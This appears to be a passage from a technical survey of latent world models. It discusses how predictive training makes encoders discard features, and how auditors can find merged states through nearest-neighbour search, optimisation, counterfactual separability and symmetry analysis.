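A model that predicts no difference between actions has g = 0 and Q = 1. For a given positive c, the error is smallest when g = c, so training on squared error pushes a model to shrink its response when it can't predict the direction well. In Subramanian's forks, g was about 0.07 and 0.15. Those sizes would be optimal if the predictor could barely predict the direction, and enlarging the response would then increase the error.

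The opposite failure also occurs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, ran five actions from each simulator state and compared the real results with those that robot video models predicted. The responses of one model, Prophet, were 0.95 times the right size, so a test of size alone would have passed it, but their average cosine with the real effects was only 0.17. Prophet showed the robot's arm moving as commanded but could show the object doing what a different action would have caused. Its errors about contact with the object were 38% larger than those of a model that predicts the same outcome for every action.

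Measuring direction over the whole code can mislead too. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested three LeWM models on a simulated running robot. Vakalis first checked that a probe could read the robot's speed from the code and detect the real effect of changed actions. The overall change in the predicted code had a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89 with the real change, but the part that carried speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Five models with a different, pretrained image encoder failed less badly, mostly by predicting too small an effect.

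It is still uncertain whether better responses lead to better control. Zhou and colleagues trained a small add-on for Prophet on the differences between forked branches, and the robot's success rate rose by 4 to 12% relative to the original in four tests. Min and colleagues fine-tuned LeWM with several training objectives and found no reliable gain in success on any task over ordinary training on the same data. In their best result on Reacher, the response error fell by 8.4%, but success changed by −2.3 percentage points (interval −8.1 to 3.5). The reduction in error may have been too small to change many of the planner's choices.

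## Features that predictive training discards

When two of Subramanian's codes matched, the images nearly always matched too, so the encoder had rarely discarded a difference between them. In other systems, the images differ visibly, but the encoder discards the difference because doing so lowers the training loss.

A JEPA can discard an unpredictable feature because its encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. Suppose one number in the code records a light that is +1 or −1 at random in each frame. The best prediction is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 at every step. If the encoder drops the light, this error disappears. The penalty against collapse doesn't prevent the encoder from dropping the light, because a predictable feature, such as a steadily moving background, can keep the codes spread out.

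### A patch that decides the reward

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested this in the QuadrantEnv environment. Each observation is a 12 × 12 grayscale image. A 3 × 3 patch in one corner shows a bit, 0 or 1, and the background is a wave pattern that moves in a fixed way. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the bit and 0 otherwise. The probability that the bit stays the same in the next frame is p_repeat. At 1 the bit never changes, and at 0.5 it is random in each frame. Changing p_repeat affects how predictable the bit is, but not how much it matters for the reward.

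Pendharkar trained identical encoders with different losses, using random actions and p_repeat at 0.5, then tried to read the bit from the code with a linear probe, where guessing scores 50%. The last column of the table is the case just described. In the other columns, the agent's action changes the bit, the bit has no effect on the reward, or both.

| Training loss | Controllable, affects reward | Controllable, no effect | Uncontrollable, no effect | Uncontrollable, affects reward |
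|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Predict the next code | 51% | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| Predict the next code, given the action | 51% | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| Predict the next code and recover the action | 67% | 67% | 52% | 52% |
| Predict the next code and the reward | 100% | 51% | 52% | 100% |

The encoders that lost the bit had not collapsed, since their codes still varied in about 40 directions. Lack of space doesn't explain the loss either, since enlarging the code from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the plain JEPA's accuracy only from 51% to 56%. In a second environment, the plain JEPA scored 61% when the bit was a coin toss and 100% when it was constant, so predictability does affect how well the encoder keeps the bit.

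It can't be the whole explanation, though. In the third row the predictor receives the action, which makes a controllable bit fully predictable, and the encoder dropped that bit too. Keeping it would have added no unavoidable error, but the loss gave the encoder little reason to keep it when the background was enough to satisfy the penalty against collapse. (The 67% in the fourth row is an average over three training runs, one of which reached 100% while the others stayed near chance.)

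### Bisimulation distance and distance between codes

Pendharkar also compared the trained code with what bisimulation requires. For two states with the same background and different bits, the bisimulation distance is the difference in reward under the same action plus a discounted term for how much their next states differ. The same action earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so the first term is 1. The next bit is a coin toss in both cases, so the second term is 0 and the distance is 1.

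Pendharkar calls this an on-policy distance, which seems to be a mistake. A random policy earns 1/2 on average in both states, and the best policy earns 1 in both, so the on-policy distance is 0 under either policy. Only the full version, which compares the states action by action, gives a distance of 1.

Pendharkar measured the separation in the trained codes as the distance between the average codes for the two values of the bit, divided by the spread of the codes. It was 0.105 for the JEPA and about 1.998 for both the reconstruction encoder and an encoder trained on the bit itself. These figures aren't in the same units as the bisimulation distance. If the spread is measured over all the codes together, two equally common classes can be at most 2 apart, so the other two encoders are almost at that maximum. The JEPA's 0.105 may be no more than sampling noise, since a probe on the same code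 scored 49%. These results come from a single training run.

The two merged states earn different rewards on the first step, but their futures have the same probabilities after that. A rollout audit would therefore have to compare rewards, because an auditor who compared only later observations would find nothing wrong.

Adding reward prediction to the training fixes the problem with few labels. The probe scored 72% with reward labels on 1% of the 20,000 training transitions, 77% with labels on 2%, and 100% with labels on 5%. But these labels are unusually informative, because the reward is 1 exactly when the action matches the bit, so the action and the reward together reveal the bit. A reward that arrived many steps later would probably require far more labels.

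### Unpredictable features that survive

Pendharkar's bit doesn't affect anything else in the image. A real traffic light is also hard to predict, but its state helps predict whether the cars will move. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue in *Predictive Closure* that this can be enough to keep the light in the code.

Let S be the set of features that the code contains, Yₜ(S) their current values and Xₜ the whole observation. If the penalty against collapse fixes how much information the code holds, an ideally trained encoder picks the set that minimises

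H(Yₜ₊₁(S) | Xₜ) + I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊₁(S) | Yₜ(S)).

The first term is the uncertainty about the features' next values that remains given the whole observation. The second is how much the prediction could improve if it used the whole observation instead of only the code. Pendharkar's bit adds one bit to the first term and does not reduce the second. A traffic light also adds to the first term, but it lowers the second if the code includes the cars.

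Levy and colleagues tested this with a randomly changing light next to two pictures. At each step, a new picture replaced one of the two. The light determined which one with probability q, and otherwise the choice was random. The light was equally random at every value of q, but a probe could read it from the code more accurately as q rose.

Features also compete for space in the code. In another experiment, the images contained two unrelated pairs of pictures, and the code had only three numbers. Making one pair more predictable made the other pair harder to read from the code, although the second pair had not changed. By the same reasoning, adding a very predictable sensor to a robot could make the encoder discard a feature it used to keep.

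### Predictable features that disappear

Training can also remove features that follow fixed rules. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM on a version of the video game Pong and measured how well a strong probe could recover the ball, the bats and the score. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than guessing the average. With default settings, LeWM's errors were 0.003 for the score, 0.999 for the ball and 1.002 for the bats. For an untrained encoder with random weights, all three errors were between 0.09 and 0.15. Training had therefore removed information about the ball and the bats that was initially present.

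The score changes slowly, so its current value almost determines its next one, and it is easy to keep. Tuning LeWM's settings mostly fixed Pong, but it helped little in one of two more complicated games and hardly at all in the other. In a game with a jumping dinosaur, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then rose back to 1. The training loss did not reflect this.

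Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that an encoder can minimise both the prediction loss and the penalty against collapse while dropping every unstable part of a system, meaning the parts where small deviations don't die out by themselves. A small example shows how. Let the state have two numbers, u and s, which change by

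u′ = 2u + a and s′ = s/2 + a.

An encoder that keeps only s has the code z = s. The next code is z′ = z/2 + a, so prediction is exact. If s has a Gaussian distribution, rescaling it also satisfies the penalty. But two states with the same s share a code even if one has u = 0 and the other has u = 0.01. If both receive the same actions, the gap between them doubles at every step and reaches 10.24 after ten steps.

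The proof shows only that the loss permits such an encoder. But in two simulated linear systems, the trained model's unstable direction was far from the true one, and controllers using its codes failed to stabilise the systems.

### Recovering the action from two codes

In all these cases the loss on predicted codes is low, so detecting the merge requires a different measurement. One option is to test whether the action can be identified from the codes before and after a step. Proposition 3.1 of *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* gives the exact amount by which a merge worsens this measure.

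Recall that two actions from one state can lead to different images with the same code, which a world model then predicts perfectly. Let the actions be a₁, with probability p, and a₂, with probability 1 − p, and let b be the single guess that the codes allow. With ā = pa₁ + (1 − p)a₂, completing the square gives the expected squared error:

p‖b − a₁‖² + (1 − p)‖b − a₂‖² = ‖b − ā‖² + p(1 − p)‖a₁ − a₂‖².

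The best guess is b = ā, which leaves an error of p(1 − p)‖a₁ − a₂‖². (The paper divides this by the number of coordinates in the action.)

The squaring encoder makes this kind of merge. From state 0, action +1 leads to state 1 and action −1 leads to state −1. Both states have the code 1, so the predictor only has to output 1. If the two actions are equally common, the best guess of the action from the codes is 0, with a squared error of 1, whereas the states themselves determine the action exactly.

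Sometimes the images don't reveal the action either, for instance when a robot pushes against a wall with two different forces and nothing moves. A general version of the result takes this into account. Let A be the action, X the two images and U their codes. The extra error caused by encoding is

E‖E[A | X] − E[A | U]‖²,

again divided by the number of coordinates. It is zero for the wall, because the best guess from the codes is no worse than the best guess from the images.

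### What predicting the action repairs

The same paper turns this measurement into a training loss, using a standard method called *inverse dynamics*. A small network predicts the action between two consecutive frames from their codes, and its error also adjusts the encoder. When the researchers added this loss to LeWM and trained on PushT with the same movements drawn in 24 visual styles, planning success rose from 9.1% to 77.2%. With a single style, it rose from 72.2% to 87.5%.

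Two controls support their explanation. Success was 76% in a matched run of the full method, 21% when the inverse dynamics loss could not adjust the encoder, and 9% when the researchers shuffled the action labels. So the benefit depends on training the encoder with correct action labels. But the researchers didn't measure whether the original encoder had merged the outcomes of different actions, which they could have checked by forking the simulator. The repair was also limited to familiar styles, and success with new ones was only 13%.

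Inverse dynamics can replace the penalty against collapse, because a constant code would make the action impossible to recover. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained an encoder this way on images of two dots, one moved by the agent and one moving at random. The code kept the agent's dot and dropped the random one. Recovering the action doesn't require the random dot's position, and keeping it would only add prediction error.

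That is the right result for a distraction, but the same argument applies to a traffic light or to Pendharkar's bit. When the actions were random, inverse dynamics recovered the bit with 52% accuracy. It recovered the bit fully when the training actions came from a policy that usually matched the bit, because recovering the action then nearly meant recovering the bit. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information that later tasks need and may keep a distraction that happens to correlate with the actions.

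In Pong, their method had an error of 0.002 for the bats and about 1 for both the ball and the score. The agent does affect the ball, but only when a bat hits it, so a loss on single steps can easily miss the effect. Toso and colleagues instead recover a whole sequence of actions from the first and last codes. For linear systems, they prove that if this recovery is exact, the code preserves every direction of the state that the actions can reach within that number of steps. The guarantee still doesn't cover a traffic light, because no sequence of actions changes it.

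Karmann and colleagues avoid action labels. They subtract each frame from the next, encode the difference, and train a network to predict that code from the codes of the two frames. They also keep LeWM's penalty, which favors slow features. All three errors in Pong fell to 0.005 or less. On four control tasks with a wood-grain background, average planning success was 20% for LeWM, 77% with inverse dynamics, 82% with their method and 86% with both. A light that changes at random appears in the difference between frames, so this loss might preserve the light, but the loss might also preserve meaningless flicker for the same reason. Their three games don't test this because they are deterministic.

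### What predicting the reward guarantees

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, prove a stronger guarantee for deterministic environments. If a model predicts both the next code and the reward perfectly everywhere, two observations that are not bisimilar cannot share a code. To see why, suppose two observations share a code. The model predicts the same reward for both, and since it makes no errors, their rewards are equal. It also predicts the same next code for both under any action, so their successors share a code and the same argument applies to them. The two observations therefore yield the same rewards under every sequence of actions, which makes them bisimilar.

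One experiment used images of zero to eight objects, where each action adds or removes one object and only one count earns a reward. Training on the reward alone separated the counts only roughly, and training on the next code alone collapsed all the images into one cluster. Training on both gave nine clusters, one for each count, because for any two counts some sequence of actions leads to the reward from one but not from the other.

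The guarantee requires zero error on every observation and action, which no test on a sample can confirm. It also covers only the reward used in training. In Pendharkar's table, reward prediction dropped both bits that didn't affect the reward, and a later task might need them.

### High reward with inaccurate predictions

A system can succeed at its task even if its code or predictions are unsound. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model *faithful* if its predicted next code always equals the encoder's code for what really happens, and no two different states share a code. The second condition is stricter than bisimulation because it forbids even harmless merges.

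They measure the first condition with *latent rollout consistency* (LRC). Starting from the code of a real observation, they run the model forward for H steps under recorded actions and compare its prediction ẑ_H with the encoder's code z_H for the real outcome:

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H).

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compute R² across many episodes. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means no better than always predicting the average code. High LRC doesn't rule out bad merges, because the encoder that kept only s in the example above would score 100% at every horizon. They therefore also use probes to check what the code contains.

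They tested DreamerV3, LeWM and TD-MPC2 on three simple control tasks. TD-MPC2 is a world model trained to predict rewards and values as well as codes. The table gives some of the results for CartPole, where the task is to swing the pole up and balance it.

| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One frame and the true velocity | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
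| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | One frame and the true velocity | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

The two versions of TD-MPC2 earn almost the same reward, but the second one's predictions are nearly useless after 30 steps. LeWM predicts accurately over 30 steps but earns a low reward, perhaps because swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps.

TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor predictions because it also learns a policy and estimates of reward and value. In one test, those parts were removed and planning used the predicted codes alone. Versions with high LRC did as well as before, but the versions trained on images did much worse on CartPole and a similar pendulum task, where their LRC was close to zero. In a separate TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks, reward and LRC had no clear relation across tasks (rank correlation −0.11). The main results also held when each model was tested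 on the states its own controller visited, so unfamiliar test data doesn't explain them.

Low LRC may be due to the predictor rather than the encoder. Part of the gap between images and true states comes from velocity, which a single frame doesn't show. But LeWM also failed in some tests where no information was missing. The researchers passed CartPole's true state through layers of a reversible transformation, which scrambles the numbers without losing information. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer and failed with two or three.

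Low LRC can also exaggerate the harm. In a test with a perfect simulator as the predictor and a slightly noisy encoder, LRC collapsed while the reward stayed high, because small errors in the starting code grew over the rollout. LRC can understate the harm too, because it gives more weight to the parts of the code that vary most. A model could mispredict a small but decisive feature, such as the color of a traffic light, and still score close to 100%.

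## Searching for merged pairs without knowing what was lost

Pendharkar had put the bit in the image and so knew to look for it, and the opposite-velocity pairs came from a proof that one frame cannot show motion. Someone auditing an unfamiliar encoder usually doesn't know in advance what it might have dropped. The auditor then has to search for matching codes first, and compare the states that produced them to learn what the encoder dropped.

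### Nearest neighbors in stored codes

The simplest search needs a simulator and recorded episodes. The auditor stores each code with a complete snapshot of the simulator, looks for pairs of close codes from different episodes, and runs both snapshots in each pair forward.

```
for every step of many recorded episodes:
    store the code, the simulator snapshot and the episode number
divide each code dimension by its standard deviation

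for each code i in a random sample:
    for each j among the k nearest codes from other episodes:
        if distance(i, j) > tolerance: skip j
        for each test sequence of actions A:
            gap   = difference between run(snapshot i, A) and run(snapshot j, A)
            noise = difference between repeated runs from one snapshot
            if gap > noise + margin: report i, j and A
```

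The margin is the smallest difference in outcome that matters for the task. Without it, the search would report almost every pair in a deterministic simulator, because two recorded states are rarely identical and even a cup displaced by a millimeter ends up somewhere different. If the environment is random, comparing the gap with the noise also requires a statistical test.

The search skips the query's own episode because consecutive frames are nearly identical and would fill the list. Clips from the same recording can also have similar codes for other reasons. In *How You Move Tells What You'll Do*, Jun, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026) found that V-JEPA 2.1, a general-purpose video encoder, gave two clips from the same recording closer codes than two clips of the same action from different recordings.

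Freed and colleagues used the first half of this procedure, without the rollouts, to compare their encoder with DreamerV3's. A simulated robot arm lifted a cube in front of photographs of 88 real rooms. For each of 5,000 frames, they found the five frames from other episodes with the nearest codes. With DreamerV3, 41% of these neighbors showed the same room as the original frame, compared with 8% for their own encoder. An encoder that ignored the room would score about 1%.

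Some of DreamerV3's nearest neighbors showed the same room as the query but a different arrangement of the gripper and cube. These pairs are good candidates for a rollout, since the arrangement affects the task and the room doesn't. But every code has a nearest neighbor, however distant, so the encoder hasn't necessarily merged a state with its nearest neighbor.

### How close counts as the same

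For a deterministic encoder, only exact equality proves that nothing downstream can separate two inputs. If their codes differ in the last decimal place, some function of the code can still tell them apart every time. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, prove this as part of a more general result. If two inputs are equally likely, the best possible accuracy at telling them apart from their codes is

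½ (1 + TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two inputs give to any one set of codes. It is 0 when the codes have the same distribution and 1 when the distributions don't overlap.

This gives a natural tolerance for encoders that add noise. The encoder of Freed and colleagues outputs an average code of length 1 in 50 dimensions, then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each dimension. For two average codes a distance D apart, the formula gives an accuracy of N(D / 0.02), where N is the cumulative normal distribution.

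| Distance between the average codes | Best possible accuracy from one code |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 84% |
| 0.04 | 98% |

A tolerance of 0.01 or 0.02 would therefore pick out pairs that even an ideal reader often confuses. The auditor has to apply it to the average codes, because noise adds up over 50 dimensions and two codes sampled for the same history are typically about 0.1 apart. With sampled codes, the tolerance would have to be about 0.1 to match a history with itself, but an ideal reader can almost always distinguish average codes that far apart.

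The policy in this system also receives a running summary of past codes. Two histories with the same current code may still have different summaries, so the auditor should compare all of the policy's inputs.

Most encoders add no noise, so the auditor needs another scale for judging whether two codes are close enough to count as merged. One option is to render the same state several times with ordinary sensor noise and measure how far the code moves. Another is the world model's typical latent prediction error, since a planner can hardly rely on differences smaller than that. Closeness on either scale doesn't prove that two states are merged, and the choice of scale can change the verdict, as the acceptance threshold did for the taxi models. Reporting results at several tolerances is safer.

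### Why raw distance misleads

As the planning results in TwoRoom showed, the codes of two states can be relatively close and still record how the states differ. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured how the distance between LeWM's codes changes with the distance between positions in that task. Positions less than 20 units apart had an average code distance of 15.9. The average rose to 20.6 for positions 80 to 100 units apart, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. A linear probe recovered the position almost perfectly from the same codes (R² = 0.99), although code distance alone suggests that the encoder doesn't preserve large displacements.

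Code distance was much more reliable at short range. For one TwoRoom goal, You and colleagues found that it ranked positions within 12 pixels of the goal almost correctly (rank correlation 0.91), but over the whole map the correlation was −0.17. A strict tolerance therefore also helps by keeping the search within the range where code distance is reliable.

The opposite error, which is harder to notice, occurs when two codes are far apart for an irrelevant reason but both omit the feature that matters. Suppose an encoder records the room in detail and ignores the cube. Two states with different rooms and different cube positions have distant codes, so a nearest-neighbor search misses them and can reveal the loss only in pairs that share a room. An auditor who can control the simulator should therefore also search with the background fixed.

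### Optimising an input until its code matches

Recorded episodes may never contain the second member of a pair. The alternative is to construct it: take an observation x₁, start from a different observation x, and adjust x to reduce

‖φ(x) − φ(x₁)‖²

while keeping x different from x₁ in some visible respect.

This method grew out of work on image classifiers. *Adversarial examples* are usually tiny changes to an image that change the classifier's answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) described the reverse problem, in which large changes to the content don't change the answer. It used invertible networks, whose output contains enough information to rebuild the image. Its technique, *metameric sampling*, keeps the part of the output that determines the class, replaces the rest with values from another image, and runs the network backwards. This produces a new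 image with exactly the same class scores as the original. The name comes from metamers, which are colors that look the same but have different physical spectra.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that altered the correct answer. Similarly, an encoder trained to ignore camera noise could plausibly also ignore a small but decisive object.

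*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the search to graph networks, looking for differently structured graphs that produce identical activations inside a network. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) needs less access to the network because it searches without gradients. It looks for images that differ as much as possible from a reference while one chosen unit responds in the same way. Matching one unit is a weaker condition than a merge, because a planner uses the whole code and the other units may still respond differently to the two images.

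Cakiroglu and colleagues avoid trial and error by using the step that shrinks an image before the encoder sees it. Suppose the software halves the width by averaging pairs of neighboring columns. Brightening one column in a pair by 10 and darkening the other by 10 leaves the small image unchanged. Real resizing uses more complicated weights, but they are whole numbers, so integer algebra can find patterns that cancel exactly. The researchers use these patterns to build visible marks that change the correct answer to a question about the picture. Of 20 preprocessing set-ups, they constructed pairs of images that shrink to the same result for 17 and proved that their construction could not work for the other three. They also tried rounding approximate solutions to whole pixel values, but none of 72 rounded candidates matched exactly, and about 1% of the output values still differed.

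### Inputs that the environment never produces

An optimized image may not correspond to any state. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, started from a white canvas and tried 50,000 random changes to single color values, keeping those that brought the code closer to a target. They changed less than 1% of the values on average, so the results look like white squares with a few specks. With CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, the specked canvases had an average similarity of 0.33 to captions such as "a photo of a irish water spaniel", compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the right class.

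When the researchers blended a canvas with a real photograph, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering. The canvases therefore seem to lie in isolated regions away from natural images. They matter for a search engine that accepts uploads from strangers, but a robot's camera won't encounter one by accident. They are also not merged pairs in the strict sense, because a similarity of 0.33 is far below the maximum of 1.

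For a rollout audit, the more basic problem is that a specked canvas has no velocities, masses or objects behind it, so there is nothing to restore and run forward. The remedy is to search over states instead of pixels. With g as the renderer, the auditor minimises

‖φ(g(s)) − φ(g(s₁))‖²

over states s that differ from s₁ by at least a chosen amount. Every candidate is then something the simulator can draw and run. Some may still be unreachable, such as a cup balanced on its rim in mid-air, so the auditor should also look for a sequence of actions that leads there. An encoder that reads histories requires this anyway, because its input includes how the system arrived.

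### Ranking pairs by their outcomes

Most close codes belong to states that really are alike, and rollouts are expensive compared with measuring distances. Among 5,000 frames there are about 12.5 million pairs. If the simulator's records show how the states or their outcomes differ, the auditor can run the most suspicious pairs first, using a score such as

(difference in outcome) / (distance between codes + ε).

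The small constant ε stops nearly identical codes from dominating the list. If ε is 0.01, a pair with a code distance of 0.01 and an outcome difference of 0.02 scores 1, while a pair with a code distance of 0.04 and an outcome difference of 5 scores 100. A plain nearest-neighbor search would rank the first pair higher.

Recorded outcomes can only suggest candidates, because the two episodes usually contain different actions. Confirming a pair still takes a rollout with matched actions.

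The same comparison can expose a lost variable across a whole dataset. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) trained LeWM on scenes with two balls, only one of which responded to the agent's actions. The codes had not collapsed, but over sampled pairs of images, the distance between codes had a correlation of 0.40 with the difference in the other ball's position and −0.0008 with the difference in the controlled ball's position. An auditor can use this result to choose which variable to examine, but it doesn't prove that the controlled ball's position is missing, since the TwoRoom codes contained positions that their distances barely reflected.

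Photographs from the web don't come with a simulator's records, so *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) used a second encoder instead. It searched two large image collections for pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. This method finds differences that nobody thought to label, but it misses any that both encoders drop and can flag some that don't affect any task.

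### Counterfactual separability

Zhou and Zhang, in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, turn the comparison of distances and outcomes into a single score for a world model. From a history h, the model predicts the latent futures Φ(h, α) and Φ(h, α′) under two action sequences, α and α′. The simulator supplies the real outcomes, y(h, α) and y(h, α′). *Counterfactual separability* (CFS) is

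AUROC( d(Φ(h, α), Φ(h, α′)), 1[y(h, α) ≠ y(h, α′)] ).

Here d is the distance between the two latent futures, and the second term is 1 if the outcomes differ and 0 if they match. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with different outcomes has a larger d than a randomly chosen pair with the same outcome. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score depends only on the order of the distances, so there is no tolerance to choose.

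The search does need outcome labels. In the Aliased Maze, corridors repeat the same textures, so distant places look nearly identical but require different moves. The label is the number of the cell, from 0 to 63, where the agent ends up. Suppose a left turn and a right turn lead to corridors that look alike. A model that predicts only the view will place the two futures close together, and the pair will lower the model's score because the cells differ. In Occluded Push, where a robot pushes an object that may be out of sight, the label is the object's position relative to the goal. Zhou and Zhang take these labels from the simulator's hidden state. On a real robot, trackers, touch sensors or people would have to supply them. Someone must therefore decide in advance which outcomes count. If the only label is a cell number, for example, the search would not show that a model had lost the information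 about whether a door was locked.

CFS compares action sequences that start from the same history, so it also doesn't test merged pairs. If an encoder gives two lookalike corridors the same code and the predictor separates "left" from "right" perfectly, CFS could be 1 even though the model cannot distinguish the corridors. An encoder audit would hold the actions fixed and vary the history, comparing d(φ(h), φ(h′)) with whether y(h, α) and y(h′, α) differ.

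Because the score is an average, it can be high despite rare failures. If 1% of the pairs with different outcomes have identical latent futures and the model separates all the others, CFS is still 0.99.

### What five model classes can support

Zhou and Zhang compared CFS with planning success for five kinds of world model, none of which trained on CFS.

| Model class | Push: CFS | Push: success | Maze: CFS | Maze: success |
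|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, reconstructs observations | 0.61 | 47.8% | 0.58 | 52.4% |
| The same, also predicts reward | 0.66 | 55.6% | 0.63 | 58.1% |
| Recurrent, contrastive training | 0.70 | 58.4% | 0.68 | 61.5% |
| Dreamer-style | 0.69 | 62.9% | 0.67 | 65.7% |
| TD-MPC-style | 0.71 | 65.1% | 0.70 | 67.3% |

The correlation is 0.94 for Occluded Push and 0.95 for the Aliased Maze, but both come from very few points. The standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.94 with five points runs from about 0.34 to 0.996. Without the weakest model, the correlations fall to 0.78 and 0.84. On both tasks, CFS also ranks the contrastive model above the Dreamer-style one, even though the Dreamer-style model succeeds more than four percentage points more often.

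A bigger problem is that the five classes rank in the same order by success on every task. The study includes a third task, Deferred Kitchen, in which early steps determine whether later ones remain possible. A model's Deferred Kitchen score correlates above 0.99 with its success on each of the other two tasks, so it predicts success better than CFS does, even though it doesn't measure separability. CFS may simply rise with general model quality. For the same reason, the Aliased Maze results hardly provide independent confirmation of the Occluded Push results. The maze results also come from the default layout, where the views are most informative, so they don't show that CFS tracks success when aliasing is severe.

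Across six versions of the researchers' own method, higher CFS always came with higher success. But all six train on outcome labels to separate futures, so they can't validate the score independently, as Zhang and Zhou acknowledge for the full method. A more convincing test would compare models of the same class that differ in CFS. The researchers trained five copies of each model from different random seeds, so some of the data for this test may already exist.

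For now, the five classes justify examining a model more closely when its CFS is low, but they don't establish a score at which it is reliable enough for a planner to use.

### Merges that follow a symmetry

Ranking pairs by outcome can also put harmless merges at the top. Freed and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbors of 20 random codes from Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. The neighbors had different backgrounds but the same pose of the arm relative to the target, and in some the whole arrangement was rotated about the center. Merging these rotated states is harmless because rotating the arm and target together doesn't change the distance between them, and because the actions control the joints, the same commands produce the same movement in rotated form. But the rotated pairs would look like serious faults if the outcome label were the absolute position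 of the arm's tip.

This merge is harmless only because the actions correspond. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, give the general condition. Let L transform the states, and let Kₛ transform the actions available in state s. The transformation is a symmetry if

R(s, a) = R(L[s], Kₛ[a]) and

T(s′ | s, a) = T(L[s′] | L[s], Kₛ[a]),

where R is the reward and T gives the probability of the next state. For the rotated arm, Kₛ leaves every action as it was. If the actions were instead "move the tip north" or "move the tip east", a quarter turn of the scene would require a quarter turn of the commands.

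CartPole shows the problem with merging states when Kₛ changes the actions. A pole falling to the left is the mirror image of one falling to the right, and the two states have the same optimal value. But Kₛ swaps the actions, because the first state requires a push to the left and the second a push to the right. If an encoder merges them, a policy that receives only the code must push the same way in both. Van der Pol and colleagues avoid this problem while preserving the symmetry by building networks whose outputs for left and right swap when the input is mirrored.

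Two distances between states capture the difference. Let d((s, a), (u, b)) measure how much the rewards and next states differ between taking action a in state s and action b in state u. Rosas contrasts

D_B(s, u) = maxₐ d((s, a), (u, a))

with the *Hausdorff distance*,

D_H(s, u) = max{ supₐ inf_b d((s, a), (u, b)), sup_b infₐ d((s, a), (u, b)) }.

D_B compares the same action in both states, while D_H compares each action with its best match in the other state. If d treats mirror images as equivalent, D_H is zero for the two falling poles but D_B is not. Rosas uses D_H to bound the error in estimated values, where a tighter bound is better. An audit of a policy that receives only the code should use D_B instead, unless a later component can detect which way the pole is falling.

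Freed and colleagues don't report rollouts from the rotated pairs. They infer the symmetry from the best sequence of actions staying the same after a rotation, but a planner also compares worse actions. A rollout test would need to restore the joint velocities as well as the positions, because the pictures of the neighbors show only the pose. It would then apply the same joint commands, including poor ones, to both arms and compare the rewards. To compare movements too, the auditor would first rotate one trajectory back, since the raw coordinates differ throughout.

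Retrieved neighbors are also unlikely to be exact rotations of each other, so the auditor could add a third run from an exactly rotated copy of the first state. If the copy behaves like the original and the neighbor doesn't, the symmetry is real but the encoder has merged states that are only approximate rotations of each other. If the copy also diverges from the original, something in the environment breaks the symmetry, such as an obstacle or a joint that cannot turn past a certain angle.

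## Estimating representation error from merged pairs and from average losses

In a random environment, an auditor needs many runs from each state in a merged pair and a rule for deciding when the results differ by more than chance would explain.

*Representation error* is how far the futures or values of merged states differ, either in the worst case or on average. A confirmed diverging pair gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, but doesn't show how much the whole encoder loses. Theorems about a world model's prediction losses give an upper bound on the error, but it is often too loose to use.

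### Early tests that split or merged states

Researchers in reinforcement learning first used such tests inside learning algorithms. In his doctoral work on hidden state in the 1990s, McCallum developed methods based on "utile distinctions". The agent starts with a few internal states and splits one only if the *return* (the total reward that follows, usually with later rewards discounted) depends on how the agent got there.

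Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, tested whether an agent could ignore one variable. They trained an agent from scratch 25 times and recorded the value it learned for each action, rather than sampled returns. They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one action could be the best whatever the variable's value. In a simulated taxi task, the test correctly found that the passenger's destination doesn't matter while the passenger is still waiting. Once the passenger was in the taxi, the destination mattered everywhere except on four squares where driving north was always right.

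The test treats a variable as irrelevant unless it finds evidence that the variable matters, so with too few training runs it could miss a relevant one. Merging states that share a best action can also be unsafe, as Jong and Stone show with a small example. Two states share a best action, but one is worth 3 and the other 1. One step earlier, the agent can take no reward and go to the state worth 3, or take a reward of 1 and go to the state worth 1. The first choice earns 3 and the second earns 2. If the agent merges the two later states, both choices seem to lead to the same state, so it learns to take the immediate reward.

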